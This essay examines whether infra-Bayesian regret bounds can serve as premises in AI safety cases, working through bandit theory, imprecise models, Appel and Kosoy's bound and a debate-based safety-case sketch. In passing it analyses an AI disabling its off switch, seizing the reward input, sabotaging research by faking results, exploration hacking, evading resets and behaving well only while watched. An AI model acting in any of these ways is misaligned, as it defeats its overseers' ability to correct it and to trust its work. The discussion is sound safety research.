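# Infra-Bayesian regret bounds as safety premises for agents built to their design

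## Regret bounds, safety cases and the agents they are about

A regret bound is a theorem that limits how much less reward a learning algorithm earns, over a given number of decisions, than a benchmark strategy chosen with knowledge of what the algorithm still has to learn. The limit holds in every environment of a stated class. Machine learning theorists mostly use such theorems to compare algorithms. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician, wants to use them to prove that an advanced AI system will be "aligned", meaning that it will pursue the goals people meant it to have. Her research programme is called the learning-theoretic agenda. Its main product so far is infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how an agent can learn and make decisions when none of its models describes the world exactly.

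A guarantee of this kind would serve as a premise in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Engineers have long written safety cases for railways and nuclear plants. Each premise needs evidence or a proof. For example, test runs can support the premise "This train stops within 900 metres on wet rails", but only for that train and for rails no worse than those in the tests. A regret bound would be a premise supported by a proof. A proof covers every case within its scope, including cases nobody thought to test, so the limits of that scope matter a good deal.

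### Regret in a simple problem

The simplest setting for regret is the multi-armed bandit. An agent has a fixed set of actions, or "arms". On each round it picks one and receives a reward between −1 and 1. Each arm's rewards follow a fixed probability distribution that the agent does not know. The agent therefore has to try different arms to learn which are good, and it receives less reward on average when it picks a poor one.

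Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, her master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, gives the standard definition of expected regret over N rounds:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(N) = N \cdot E^{*} - \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}[r_n]$$

Here E* is the average reward of the best arm and r_n is the reward the agent receives in round n. The first term is the total reward that someone who knew the best arm would expect from playing it every round. The sum is the agent's expected total reward while it learns. If the best arm's average reward is 0.5 and the agent averages 0.4 over 1,000 rounds, the agent's regret is 100.

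A classical algorithm for this problem is Upper Confidence Bound, or UCB. It plays every arm once. After that it gives each arm a score, the arm's average reward so far plus a bonus of 2√(ln N / t), where t counts how often it has played that arm, and it plays whichever arm scores highest. In a run of a million rounds the bonus is about 0.74 after 100 plays of an arm and about 0.07 after 10,000. A high score means either that the arm is good, in which case playing it costs nothing, or that the algorithm has tried it too little, in which case a few more plays shrink the bonus and the algorithm moves on. For K arms, the thesis states this bound:

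$$\mathrm{Regret}(N) \le 8\sqrt{K N \ln N} + 3K$$

With 10 arms and a million rounds, the square root is about 11,754 and the full bound is about 94,061, or 0.09 per round on a scale from −1 to 1. Because the bound grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the bound on the loss per round falls towards zero in longer runs. The bound is useless for short runs. With 10 arms and 1,000 rounds it is about 2,133, but no agent could lose more than 2,000 in that time.

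The thesis also gives a much lower regret bound for UCB when the best arm beats the runner-up by a clear margin. For a margin of 0.5, the bound drops from 94,061 to about 4,450. The thesis also shows that every policy (a rule for choosing actions from past experience) has regret of at least √(KN)/10 on some bandit, or about 316 here, so no policy can guarantee zero regret on every bandit.

### What the theorem covers

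Under the UCB theorem, the expected regret of UCB, set up for N rounds, is at most the stated amount for every N and every assignment of fixed reward distributions to the arms. The algorithm is fixed before the environment is chosen, so the same program has to meet this bound in every environment in the class, including the worst one for it. Its user needs to know only that the environment belongs to the class, not which environment it is. This class, the set of models that the algorithm can learn and the theorem covers, is usually called the hypothesis class.

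The theorem, however, is specifically about UCB. If another program had earned as much as UCB over ten thousand trials, the theorem would still imply nothing about that program's performance on trial 10,001, because the proof relies on the scores and bonuses that UCB computes, and the other program may compute something else. To apply the bound to that program, its builders would have to prove that its choices match UCB's, or stay close enough to them to add only a known amount of regret. From here on, an agent built to the design means a system that runs the algorithm named in the theorem, or one proved to approximate it.

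The hypothesis class is just as strict a limit, because an agent can have low regret inside it and still do disastrously outside it. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, a technical review of the subject, gives an example in which an agent chooses between two actions, one always better than the other, and its hypothesis class contains only bandits. The agent's policy is to take the worse action as long as the observations alternate perfectly between two values, then switch permanently to the better action once the pattern breaks. In a bandit the pattern soon breaks, so the policy wastes little more than two rounds on average, whichever bandit it faces, and its regret is low. In a world that really does alternate, it takes the worse action forever. Adding simple alternating worlds to the hypothesis class doesn't solve the problem, since the policy can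 depend on some other orderly pattern that the richer class makes improbable. The review concedes that the example is somewhat contrived, and ordinary training might never produce such a policy. But the regret bound doesn't rule it out, and a safety premise based on the bound can rely only on what the bound rules out.

### Why the true world is missing from the class

The assumption here is realizability, which means that the true environment is exactly one of the models in the hypothesis class. This is reasonable for a row of slot machines but fails for an agent acting in the wider world, as Gelb (2025) explains in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*. An agent cannot hold a model that takes more computation than the agent itself has, and the world contains the agent's own hardware and much more, often including other agents that are modelling this one. A Bayesian agent,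 which spreads its belief over a set of exact models and updates on what it sees, therefore gives the truth a probability of zero from the start. Kosoy, whom Gelb quotes, describes this as "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity."

Being slightly wrong is sometimes harmless. If a coin strictly alternates heads and tails, an agent that assumes the coin has a fixed bias will settle on a probability of one half, which is the best its models allow. But if the coin gives one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, doubling the run each time, the same agent will end every run with a probability near 2/3 on the side that is about to stop coming up. More data does not help, because the agent takes longer to recover each time.

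A commenter on Gelb's post objected that a learner can recognise a hypothesis without being able to simulate it. For example, a function might label each network of points with the size of the largest group in which all the points are connected to each other, or with the size of the largest group in which none are. Both numbers are very hard to compute in general. But a learner that can choose its own queries can tell the two hypotheses apart by submitting a network with every possible connection. The label will be the total number of points if the first hypothesis is true and 1 if the second is. A reply in the same thread accepted the example but argued that such cases are rare, and that any hypothesis class people can write down and an algorithm can feasibly learn is unlikely to contain an exact description of the universe. That seems right for agents in the open world, but the objection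 still applies in small settings where the designers already know most of what there is to know.

### Imprecise models and the maximin value

Infra-Bayesianism responds by using imprecise models, which can specify what the agent knows and leave the rest open. An imprecise model gives each action a convex set of probability distributions over outcomes, rather than the single distribution an ordinary model gives. A set is convex if it contains every blend of any two of its distributions.

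Kosoy illustrates the idea with a bet that pays 100 dollars if a ball drawn from an urn of red and black balls is red. Suppose the bet costs 45 dollars and the agent knows only that between 40 and 60 percent of the balls are red. Rejecting the bet yields zero for certain. Accepting it yields an expected gain between −5 dollars, if 40 percent are red, and +15 dollars, if 60 percent are. The agent compares the worst cases, −5 and 0, and rejects the bet. If the bet costs 30 dollars, the worst case of accepting is +10, so the agent accepts. The maximin value is the best expected reward an agent can secure if nature always picks the worst distribution the model allows. Here it is 0 dollars at the higher price and 10 dollars at the lower. "Nature" stands for the minimum in the formula, so there need not be an actual opponent. The thesis treats the adversary as a way to represent caution about uncertainty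 that comes without probabilities.

Choosing at random can raise this value, although it never can for an agent with a single distribution. Suppose the agent can also buy a bet on black for 45 dollars. Either bet alone has a worst case of −5. If the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between them, its expected gain is +5 whatever the urn contains, because a larger share of red lowers the expected gain from one bet by as much as it raises the expected gain from the other.

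Gelb gives an example in which this caution avoids a loss. A powerful predictor called Omega has two yes-or-no questions, each with even odds of "yes", and chooses which one to ask. A player may bet on the answer or decline. A correct bet wins 1.10 dollars and a wrong one loses 1 dollar. Bob, a Bayesian who assumes that his bet has no influence on the true answer, expects to gain five cents per bet, so he plays. But he would get both questions right only a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, Omega asks one he gets wrong, so he loses 47.5 cents a round on average. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, declines because her model includes every way Omega might choose its questions, and every bet has a negative value in the worst case.

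Regret can be defined for imprecise models by changing the benchmark. The agent's regret is N times the maximin value of the true imprecise model, minus the agent's worst-case expected total reward under that model. Kosoy acknowledges that this is a weaker notion than the usual one. If the urn in the earlier example actually holds 60 percent red balls and the bet costs 45 dollars, an agent that always rejects the bet gives up 15 dollars a round. Its regret is still zero, because zero was the most it could guarantee itself under the model.

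The weaker benchmark allows regret bounds to cover more environments. In one example from the thesis, a program sets traffic lights in a town where residents drive either to the beach or to the cinema. The total number of trips is steady on average, but the split between the two depends on the weather, the films showing and even the lights themselves. No fixed distribution describes that split, so the ordinary bandit theorems do not apply. An imprecise model can describe the town by fixing the average total and leaving the split open, and the thesis proves a bound for its own algorithm that grows roughly as the square root of the number of days. The bound still requires some model in the class to be true of the town, but that model can leave some of the town's behaviour unspecified.

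### The learning-theoretic agenda

Kosoy first set out the agenda in 2018. She told Petillo in an introductory interview that it aims for a general mathematical theory of agents, meaning systems that have goals, learn sophisticated models of the world and use those models to make long-term plans. With such a theory, one could define an aligned agent rigorously and then look for algorithms that provably fit the definition. Some of the proofs might rely on conjectures, as proofs in cryptography do. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* calls this approach "desiderata-first" because it sets the criteria for safety before looking for an algorithm, and contrasts it with the more popular approach of starting from a promising algorithm and working out how to make it safe.

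Kosoy and Alex Appel began the infra-Bayesian part in 2020 with a series of posts, which Filan (2021) interviewed Kosoy about on a podcast. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, a version for agents that regard themselves as computations within the physical universe, followed in November 2021. The bandit thesis came in 2024, and a much more general bound, for robust online decision making, came in 2025. In May 2026, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) implemented the idea in working code. Other parts of the programme deal with problems that imprecise models do not solve, especially traps, which are mistakes an agent cannot undo.

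Very few people have done all this work. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated funding request, Kosoy describes a team of two, herself and Appel, at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). They had spent about $400,000 in the preceding year, from a mix of public and philanthropic funders. The request was for a third researcher's salary, and it raised nothing.

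Kosoy argues for putting theory before design in *AI Alignment Metastrategy*, a post from December 2023. She says researchers should first develop the theory far enough to propose a design with high confidence, then test it in ways that carry little risk even if the theory is wrong, and only then build something powerful. She contrasts this with the plan she attributes to the leading AI companies, which is to find a more capable system by any means, try to align it, check the result with experiments and repeat. She thinks the experiments are the weak point, because a capable system might behave well only while people have power over it, and tests of behaviour would not reveal this. Tools for reading a system's internal reasoning might reveal it, but she argues that without a theory nobody could tell whether the tools worked. She also says the main way her own plan can fail is that somebody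 else builds a dangerous system first.

### How a trained network differs

Engineers at those companies start by choosing a network architecture and a measure of error, rather than an algorithm for acting well. A short, fully specified algorithm called stochastic gradient descent (SGD) then adjusts the network's numerical weights, often many billions of them, in small steps that reduce the error on batches of examples. Nobody writes the procedure that the finished network follows when it acts. In the interview with Petillo, Kosoy adds that engineers arrived at the architectures largely by trial and error, and that theorists cannot yet describe the class of models such networks learn in practice, beyond some results for networks of two or three layers and other simplified cases. By contrast, the UCB theorem specifies both an algorithm and a class.

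Kosoy thinks her theory could still be useful for such networks. She described three routes to impact to Petillo. One is to develop new algorithms with proofs. Another is to combine the theory of agents with a future theory of deep learning, or with well-supported conjectures about it. The third is analogy. Deep Q-learning, a method for training networks to act, resembles Q-learning, a simpler method that theorists understand well, and a future system might similarly resemble a provably aligned toy model. The resemblance could guide the system's designers, but the toy model's regret bound would not apply to the system.

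## What an alignment argument needs from a regret bound

Even if a deployed system ran the algorithm in a theorem, the proof would only be about reward. A safety case has to end with a claim about harm, such as "this system will not cause a catastrophe while it does this company's research". Getting from a claim about reward to one about harm takes several more premises, and a proof alone cannot settle the ones about the world and the people who use the system.

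### The argument step by step

Suppose a system will make T decisions and receive a reward for each one. Let M be the highest possible total reward, and suppose a catastrophe would leave the total at least B below M. Let R be the regret bound, and let g be the gap between M and the benchmark's expected total. The aim is to limit p, the probability that the system causes a catastrophe.

1. The theorem shows that the algorithm's expected total is at most R below the benchmark's in every environment in the hypothesis class.
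2. The deployed system runs that algorithm, and the real world fits the class. The system's expected total is therefore at least M − g − R.
3. The reward reflects what people want, so a catastrophe costs at least B. The system's expected total is therefore at most M − pB.
4. Both statements can hold only if pB is no larger than R + g, so

$$p \le \frac{R + g}{B}$$

If the benchmark loses nothing (g = 0), the regret bound is 1,000 and a catastrophe reduces reward by 100,000, then the probability of catastrophe is at most 1 percent. The same argument applies to an infra-Bayesian bound, with the maximin value as the benchmark, because the system's expected reward in the real world cannot be lower than its worst case under a model that is true of the world.

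The theorem supplies only R. For the conclusion to hold, and to be worth having, seven conditions have to be met:

1. The deployed system runs the algorithm in the theorem, or one proved to approximate it.
2. The real world fits the hypothesis class.
3. The benchmark is good enough to be safe, which means that g is small compared with B.
4. The reward is what people want, so that every catastrophe lowers it by at least B.
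5. Learning does no irreversible harm.
6. The bound is small at a realistic horizon, meaning for the number of decisions the system will actually make.
7. The algorithm is feasible to run.

### What each condition involves

Reading a system's code isn't enough to check that it runs the right algorithm. A theorem about an algorithm covers only the actions it takes through its intended outputs, such as text on a screen. If a program exploited a bug in its operating system to send messages over the internet, the theorem wouldn't cover that action. Kosoy has suggested running the algorithm under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it, but this is extremely slow. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety engineers start by drawing a "system boundary" between the parts of the world they are responsible for and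 the environment. If they draw it too small, their argument leaves out some risks. A regret bound already has a small boundary, so a safety case would have to deal separately with the hardware and everything else outside it.

Long also describes the "operational design domain", which is the set of conditions under which engineers argue that their system is safe. The hypothesis class has much the same role in a regret bound. An inspector can check directly whether the rails are wet, but a hypothesis class is a set of mathematical models, so somebody has to show that every situation in the design domain fits at least one of them.

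Imprecise models make it easier to have a model that is true of the world, but they weaken what a regret bound guarantees. The model that allows every probability distribution is true of every world, but its maximin value is the lowest possible reward, so an agent could do something terrible and still have zero regret.

The benchmark therefore needs checking too. If a model allows for a 5 percent chance of catastrophe whatever the agent does, the maximin value already includes that loss. The gap g is then at least 0.05B, so the argument cannot bound p below 5 percent even if regret is zero. Ordinary benchmarks have a similar weakness, since the best available action is still dangerous if all of them are. One remedy is to ensure the agent always has a safe action available, such as handing the decision back to a person.

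The condition on reward carries a lot of the weight, because Kosoy's approach deals with most specific dangers indirectly. Take the worry that an AI system would disable its own off switch. If doing so lowered the total reward by more than the regret bound, an algorithm that met the bound could not do it reliably, and nobody would need a separate proof about off switches. Kosoy compares this with cryptography, where a proof of security covers every attack within its assumptions without listing them. But the argument works only if the reward registers the harm. If the reward is a score that an operator types in, an agent that seizes the keyboard and gives itself full marks has no regret at all. (Physicalist superimitation, which comes later, is Kosoy's proposal for having the AI infer what its user wants.)

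The indirect route may also be harder than it looks. If some type of learner tends to develop goals of its own, any proof of a low regret bound for it would still have to rule out such goals.

Irreversible harm is a problem because most of these algorithms learn that an action is bad by trying it. If one of ten arms blows up the plant, UCB will pull that arm within ten rounds. The usual theorems exclude such cases by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake. Proofs without that assumption need something else, such as help from a person who already knows what to avoid.

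A bound can also be true but far too large to use, even when every mistake is reversible. For example, a door with two buttons might open only after the right sequence of 40 presses and give no feedback until the fortieth. A few lines plus the code are enough to describe the door, but there are about 1.1 trillion possible codes, and an agent can try only 25,000 of them in a million presses. If all the reward lies behind the door, any bound that covers every such door has to allow for losing almost all of it. Failing to open a door is harmless in itself, but R includes harmless losses as well as harmful ones, so the limit on p is useless for a hypothesis class that includes these doors.

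An algorithm may learn from few rounds of experience and still need an infeasible amount of computation in each round. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Pathak, 2026) describes a paper by Pathak and Kosoy on bandit problems with imprecise models. They found a class of these problems that an algorithm can learn efficiently in both rounds and computation. They also showed that most ways of widening the class make the problem NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P equals NP, which most researchers doubt. The known boundary of what is feasible therefore already falls within bandit problems.

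Many existing proofs concern idealised agents that no computer could run. In *Learning Theory*, part of its research agenda, the UK government's AI Security Institute asks for guarantees about agents that can run on the hardware leading companies use. Such guarantees are difficult to get because a richer hypothesis class is more likely to contain a model that fits the world, but it usually makes the bound larger and the algorithm slower.

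### What a low average allows

Say a system makes a million decisions and has a regret bound of 1,000. Each decision earns 1 if it is acceptable and 0 if it is a total failure, and the benchmark never fails. The bound then allows 1,000 total failures, or one in every thousand decisions. That rate would be excellent for a spam filter but unacceptable for a system that could start a war. Because the bound limits an expected value, it also allows a 0.1 percent chance that every decision is a total failure.

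Making the reward reflect the stakes does not tighten the limit on the probability of catastrophe if the theorem uses only the range of the rewards. Suppose one catastrophe loses B times as much reward as an ordinary failure, so the rewards cover a range B times as wide. The theorem still applies if one divides the rewards by B, but converting the result back into ordinary units multiplies the regret bound by B. If B is a million, the bound rises from 1,000 to a billion, which equals the loss from 1,000 catastrophes. In the formula for p, R grows in proportion to B, so their ratio is still 1,000, but a useful limit on a probability has to be below 1.

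The ratio shrinks only if B grows while R stays fixed. This can happen when a catastrophe lowers the rewards for later decisions, each still scored from 0 to 1. A disaster at the halfway point that reduces every later reward to zero loses 500,000 units, so a regret bound of 1,000 would limit the probability of a disaster by then to 0.2 percent. But the theorem would have to cover worlds in which one decision can ruin all the rest, which the usual theorems leave out. A disaster 500 decisions before the end would also lose only 500 units, so the bound would allow it even if it were certain to happen, unless the reward also counted harm after the run was over.

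Better algorithms can't close this gap in general. For two arms and a million rounds, with rewards between 0 and 1, the thesis's lower bound on worst-case regret is about 71. A safety case that allows at most a 1 percent chance of a single catastrophic decision would need a regret bound of about 0.01 on the same scale, and no policy achieves that on every two-armed bandit. The safety case therefore needs another premise, such as a narrower hypothesis class or a setting in which no single decision can do much damage.

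Another option is to estimate the chance of rare disasters directly. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, is attempting this for trained networks. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to monitor structure as it forms in a network during training, and to use that structure to estimate how likely the finished network is to fail catastrophically. Developers would then train the network to lower the estimate. The method's main advantage over testing is that it would not need even one example of a catastrophic failure. It would need a description of the inputs the network will meet, so it would still depend on whether the real world fits its assumptions. The method is still a hope, as Winer acknowledges.

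### A safety case built on average error

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at AISI (2025) set out a safety argument that uses a regret bound. They chose a setting where individual failures do little harm. An AI company uses a slightly superhuman AI system to do AI research, and the worry is that the system will sabotage the research, for example by faking results. One copy of the system works in a datacentre with no outside connection. In a run of perhaps 12 hours, it does work that would take people a week or two and returns something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre. Another copy answers researchers' questions but cannot run code.

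The company trains the system through debate. In the sketch's version, a "prover" breaks its answer to a question into smaller claims and an "estimator" gives each one a probability. Human judges, or a model that imitates them, settle the small claims at the end, and the result determines both sides' rewards. The hope is that people can check the pieces of an argument even when they can't check the whole, and that honesty is then the best strategy for both sides.

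The safety case makes four main claims:

1. Training has brought the system close to a global equilibrium of the debate game, a state in which neither side could do much better with a different strategy.
2. In any such state, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases, ε′.
3. While the system is in use, its error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε, because the company keeps training it.
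4. A system with an error rate of ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

The argument uses the regret bound in its claim about continued training. Buhl and colleagues use Paul Christiano's term "low-stakes" for a setting in which a few decisions can do only a little damage. Let ρ be the most damage any one decision can do, and k the number of steps between rounds of retraining. If the training objective were perfect, the system's total over T steps would fall short of an aligned system's by at most a constant times ρk√T. Ignoring the constant, the bound for a million steps is 1,000 when ρ and k are both 1, and 10,000 if the company retrains only every ten steps.

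Debate is not a perfect objective, so they add a term for the remaining mistakes:

$$\mathrm{Regret} = O(\rho k \sqrt{T} + \rho\,\varepsilon' T)$$

If the error rate is 0.1 percent and ρ and k are again 1, both terms equal 1,000 after a million steps. After 100 million steps, the learning term is 10,000 and the error term is 100,000. More experience therefore never brings the bound on the average loss below the error rate.

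The sketch gets from an error rate to safety by counting bad actions. Nobody can tell in advance which mistakes the judges will miss, so Buhl and colleagues assume that every mistake is as harmful as a fully competent saboteur could make it. They then argue that successful sabotage would take at least Z bad actions, partly because a separately trained checker debates each finished paper several times and the company discards any paper that fails once. They still have to show that the system cannot make Z mistakes in one run.

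The chance of reaching Z mistakes in one run depends heavily on how mistakes are spread across runs. Suppose, for illustration, that a run has 10,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1 percent, and Z is 50. The average is then 10 mistakes per run. If mistakes were independent of each other, the chance of 50 in one run would be less than one in a billion billion. But a system trying to deceive its developers would not make mistakes at random, and the average would also be 10 if four runs in five contained no mistakes and the fifth contained 50. The error rate therefore has to hold within each run. Bad actions also must not add up from one run to the next, which the resets are meant to prevent. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that a system might interfere with the resets, or that separate runs might coordinate without communicating because they come from the same model.

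This is also why the sketch covers only settings that tolerate some errors. Where a single mistake could be catastrophic, Z is 1, and an error rate of 0.1 percent over 10,000 actions is far too high. Continued training doesn't help, because the correction arrives after the harm. In its research agenda, AISI likewise describes the guarantee from continued training as average-case and notes that single errors could still occur. One idea for high-stakes settings is to apply the correction to candidate actions before the system carries one out, but Buhl and colleagues think this would be only part of a solution.

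The sketch is about a trained network, so it has to replace some of the seven conditions with other claims.

| Condition | What the debate sketch relies on |
|---|---|
| The system runs the algorithm | Evidence that training has come close to the best strategies in the debate game |
| The world fits the class | Continued training on whatever the system meets in use |
| The benchmark is safe | Comparison with an aligned system |
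| The reward is what people want | Judges without large systematic errors, on research questions that exclude value judgements |
| No irreversible harm | An isolated datacentre, regular resets and checks on each paper |
| The bound is small | Frequent retraining and a low error rate |
| The algorithm is feasible | A proof that the estimator needs only a polynomial factor more computation than the prover |

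The weakest entry is probably the claim about training, which takes the place of a specified algorithm. A network might avoid certain high-reward strategies during training so that training never reinforces them, a problem known as exploration hacking. The safety case needs a guarantee that this has not happened, and Buhl and colleagues say they do not know how to get a robust one. Their evidence that gradient descent can find the right strategies at all is a result about simple games whose strategies, unlike those of debate, fit in a table. They conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. It does show that a regret bound can describe how a trained network's errors add up if training has worked, but that other evidence is needed to show that it has.

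### What developers rely on now

Current safety arguments rest mostly on tests and monitoring of particular models. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from several other kinds of misalignment. Anthropic bases the claim about unnoticed misalignment on its experience with earlier models, its knowledge of how it trained the current ones, and its tests of their behaviour. It acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their capabilities may change suddenly with scale. The claim about covert capabilities rests on what the models cannot yet do, so it becomes harder to defend as models become more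 capable. A regret bound would not have that particular weakness, provided its conditions still held.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They judged that the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it redacted nothing. If limited ability is the main reason for confidence, the argument weakens as models become more capable. A regret bound would not have that particular weakness, provided its conditions still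 held.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company contains models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when staff use them, and adds further safeguards before public release. These measures limit what a badly behaved model can do, much as the sealed datacentre does in the debate sketch, and they do not depend on knowing which algorithm the model runs.

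OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It treats full safety cases as a long-term goal, because new and complex behaviour at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power.

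Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Westover thinks the likely result of safety-case-based pacing is that companies will continue dangerous work with a stamp of approval. The seven conditions don't refute this argument, since nobody has met them all for a capable system, but they give auditors specific questions to ask if a company ever offers a regret bound as evidence.

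A different complaint is that developers write safety cases too late. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) contrasts alignment safety cases, which mostly justify a finished system, with established practice in safety-critical industries, where engineers use the safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. Kosoy's plan fits that practice better at the start, because the theory would shape the design before anyone built the system. Even with a proof, developers would still need to check the system later. A company might move the system to work that no model in its hypothesis class describes, or its users might come to want something the reward leaves out. In either case, the safety case would fail even though the regret bound it was built on remained true.

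## The regret bound for robust online decision making

In the thesis that introduced imprecise bandits, Kosoy hoped that later work would extend its bounds to reinforcement learning, where an agent's actions change the situation it faces next. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends them to reinforcement learning problems that restart after a fixed number of steps. It also proves a general theorem that covers both bandits and these restarting problems. The theorem bounds regret in terms of how hard it is to predict the environment and how hard it is to act well on imperfect predictions.

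### The setting

In each of T rounds, an agent chooses an action a, sees an observation o and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The reward is a function of a and o that the agent knows in advance, but the agent doesn't know how observations depend on its actions. For each action a, every model M in the hypothesis class specifies a convex set M(a) of distributions over observations. The true environment is consistent with M if, after every possible history, its distribution over observations for each action a lies in M(a).

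On each round, nature may choose a different distribution from those sets, and its choice may depend on everything the agent has done so far. One of Appel and Kosoy's examples is a household robot that cooks, cleans and moves objects around people. Fixed probabilities describe the robot's own movements and the objects fairly well. People are harder to predict and may react to what the robot did last week in ways that no model describes, so the model leaves their behaviour largely unspecified.

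Appel and Kosoy argue that the other existing ways to relax realizability all have major limitations. One adds a term to the regret bound that grows with the distance between the real environment and the agent's models. This usually requires a model that is roughly right in every state, but realistic approximations tend to be accurate only in particular regions. Another lets the environment change arbitrarily between trials, but the environment must still have a simple, exact description within each trial. A third trains the agent in a simulator and protects it against small deviations from the simulation, which requires an accurate simulator.

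The guaranteed reward of an action under a model is its worst-case expected reward:

$$f^M(a) = \min_{\mu \in M(a)} \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \mu}[r(a,o)]$$

The maximin value of M is the highest guaranteed reward over all actions. As in the thesis, regret compares an algorithm π with that value, in the worst environment θ that is consistent with M:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, M, T) = \max_{\theta \,\text{consistent with}\, M} \left( T \cdot \max_a f^M(a) - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(a_t, o_t)\right] \right)$$

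Several models can be true of the same environment, which can make this benchmark stricter than it looked in the urn example, where an agent could refuse a good bet forever without regret. If 60 percent of the balls are red, "40 to 60 percent" and "55 to 65 percent" are both true. With the bet priced at 45 dollars, the narrower model guarantees a gain of 10 dollars a round. If the class contains that model, an algorithm with low regret on every model in the class must earn nearly 10 dollars a round on average, even though nobody tells it which models are true.

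### Why the benchmark is not the best action in hindsight

Theorists who study adversarial environments usually compare an algorithm with the best fixed action in hindsight, the one that would have earned the most against the choices nature actually made. This benchmark is more demanding than the maximin value, and in this setting it can be impossible to meet.

The locked door from the previous section shows why, if we treat it as a password game with many episodes, each consisting of one attempt at the code followed by a reward. The agent's model allows any reward from 0 to 1. Nature secretly fixes one sequence of presses and gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent enters it and 0 otherwise. The best policy in hindsight enters the code every time and gets a reward of 1 per episode. With 1.1 trillion possible codes, an agent that has to guess will almost certainly have no reward after a billion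 episodes, so its regret against that policy will be a billion. No algorithm can do better in general, even with a model this simple.

Appel and Kosoy cite a theorem by Yi Tian and colleagues, which proves that for a certain family of robust problems, regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the number of steps in an episode. The maximin benchmark avoids this. In the password game, the maximin value is 0 because nature could withhold the reward whatever the agent does. The drawback is that an agent that never finds the code also meets the benchmark.

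### The decision-estimation coefficient

The theorem builds on the decision-estimation coefficient (DEC), which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021 for ordinary models. An agent that predicts what each action will lead to can correct errors that show up in its observations. The danger is that the true model looks almost the same as the prediction under the actions the agent is taking, but has a much better action that the agent is neglecting. The DEC measures how much reward the agent can lose per round in this case when it chooses its actions as well as possible.

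To say how alike two distributions are, Foster and colleagues use the squared Hellinger distance:

$$D_H^2(\mu,\nu) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_o \left(\sqrt{\mu(o)} - \sqrt{\nu(o)}\right)^2$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no outcome in common. It is about 0.005 between a fair coin and one that lands heads 60 percent of the time.

With imprecise models, the distance must be measured in one direction, from the prediction to the model. Appel and Kosoy take each distribution in the prediction, find the nearest distribution in the model, and use the largest of these distances. A prediction of 50 percent red balls is at distance zero from the model "40 to 60 percent", since an urn that fits the model could behave as predicted. For a prediction of 70 percent, the distance to the model is the distance between 70 percent and 60 percent.

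Their version, the fuzzy DEC, is

$$\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal{H}, \bar{M}) = \min_{p} \max_{\mu} \left\{ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} f^M(a') - f^{\bar{M}}(a)\right] \;\middle|\; \mathbb{E}\left[D_H^2(\bar{M}(a) \to M(a))\right] \le \varepsilon^2 \right\}$$

Here M̄ is the prediction and p is the agent's probability distribution over actions. The weights μ on the models in the class total at most 1, and both expectations average over models weighted by μ and actions drawn from p. The first expectation averages the shortfall, which is the best reward that M guarantees minus the reward the agent expects from its own prediction. For each p, the maximum is the largest average shortfall that any choice of weights can give while the average distance stays within ε². The agent uses the p that makes this maximum smallest. The DEC of the whole class, dec_ε(H), is this smallest maximum for the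 worst possible prediction.

"Fuzzy" refers to the limit on distance. Because the weights may add up to less than 1, a model twice as far away as the limit allows can still have a weight of one half, and then half of its shortfall counts. An earlier version by Foster and colleagues used a hard cutoff that excluded every model beyond the limit. When Appel and Kosoy tried to extend the corresponding algorithm to imprecise models, they could not prove any regret guarantee for models beyond the cutoff, so they softened it.

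### From predictions to decisions

The algorithm is called Estimations to Decisions, or E2D, and Appel and Kosoy adapted it from the same line of work. It relies on a separate program, the estimator, for its predictions. Each round has four steps:

1. The estimator predicts the distribution of observations for every action, using the history so far.
2. E2D finds the action probabilities p that minimise the fuzzy DEC for this prediction, over all the models it has not yet ruled out.
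3. It draws an action from p and receives an observation.
4. It rules out every model whose distance from the predictions, added up over all rounds so far, exceeds a limit β.

Two bounds describe the quality of the estimator, and each must hold with probability at least 1 − δ. The inaccuracy bound β limits the total squared distance between the predictions and any true model. The optimism bound α limits the total amount by which the predicted rewards exceed the rewards the environment offers.

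β would be enough for ordinary models, because accurate predictions cannot be very optimistic, but imprecise models need both. Suppose a true model guarantees that an arm's reward is at least 0.7, the actual reward is 0.8, and the estimator keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction is consistent with the model, so the distance is zero. But it is still 0.1 too high on every round, which adds up to 100,000 over a million rounds.

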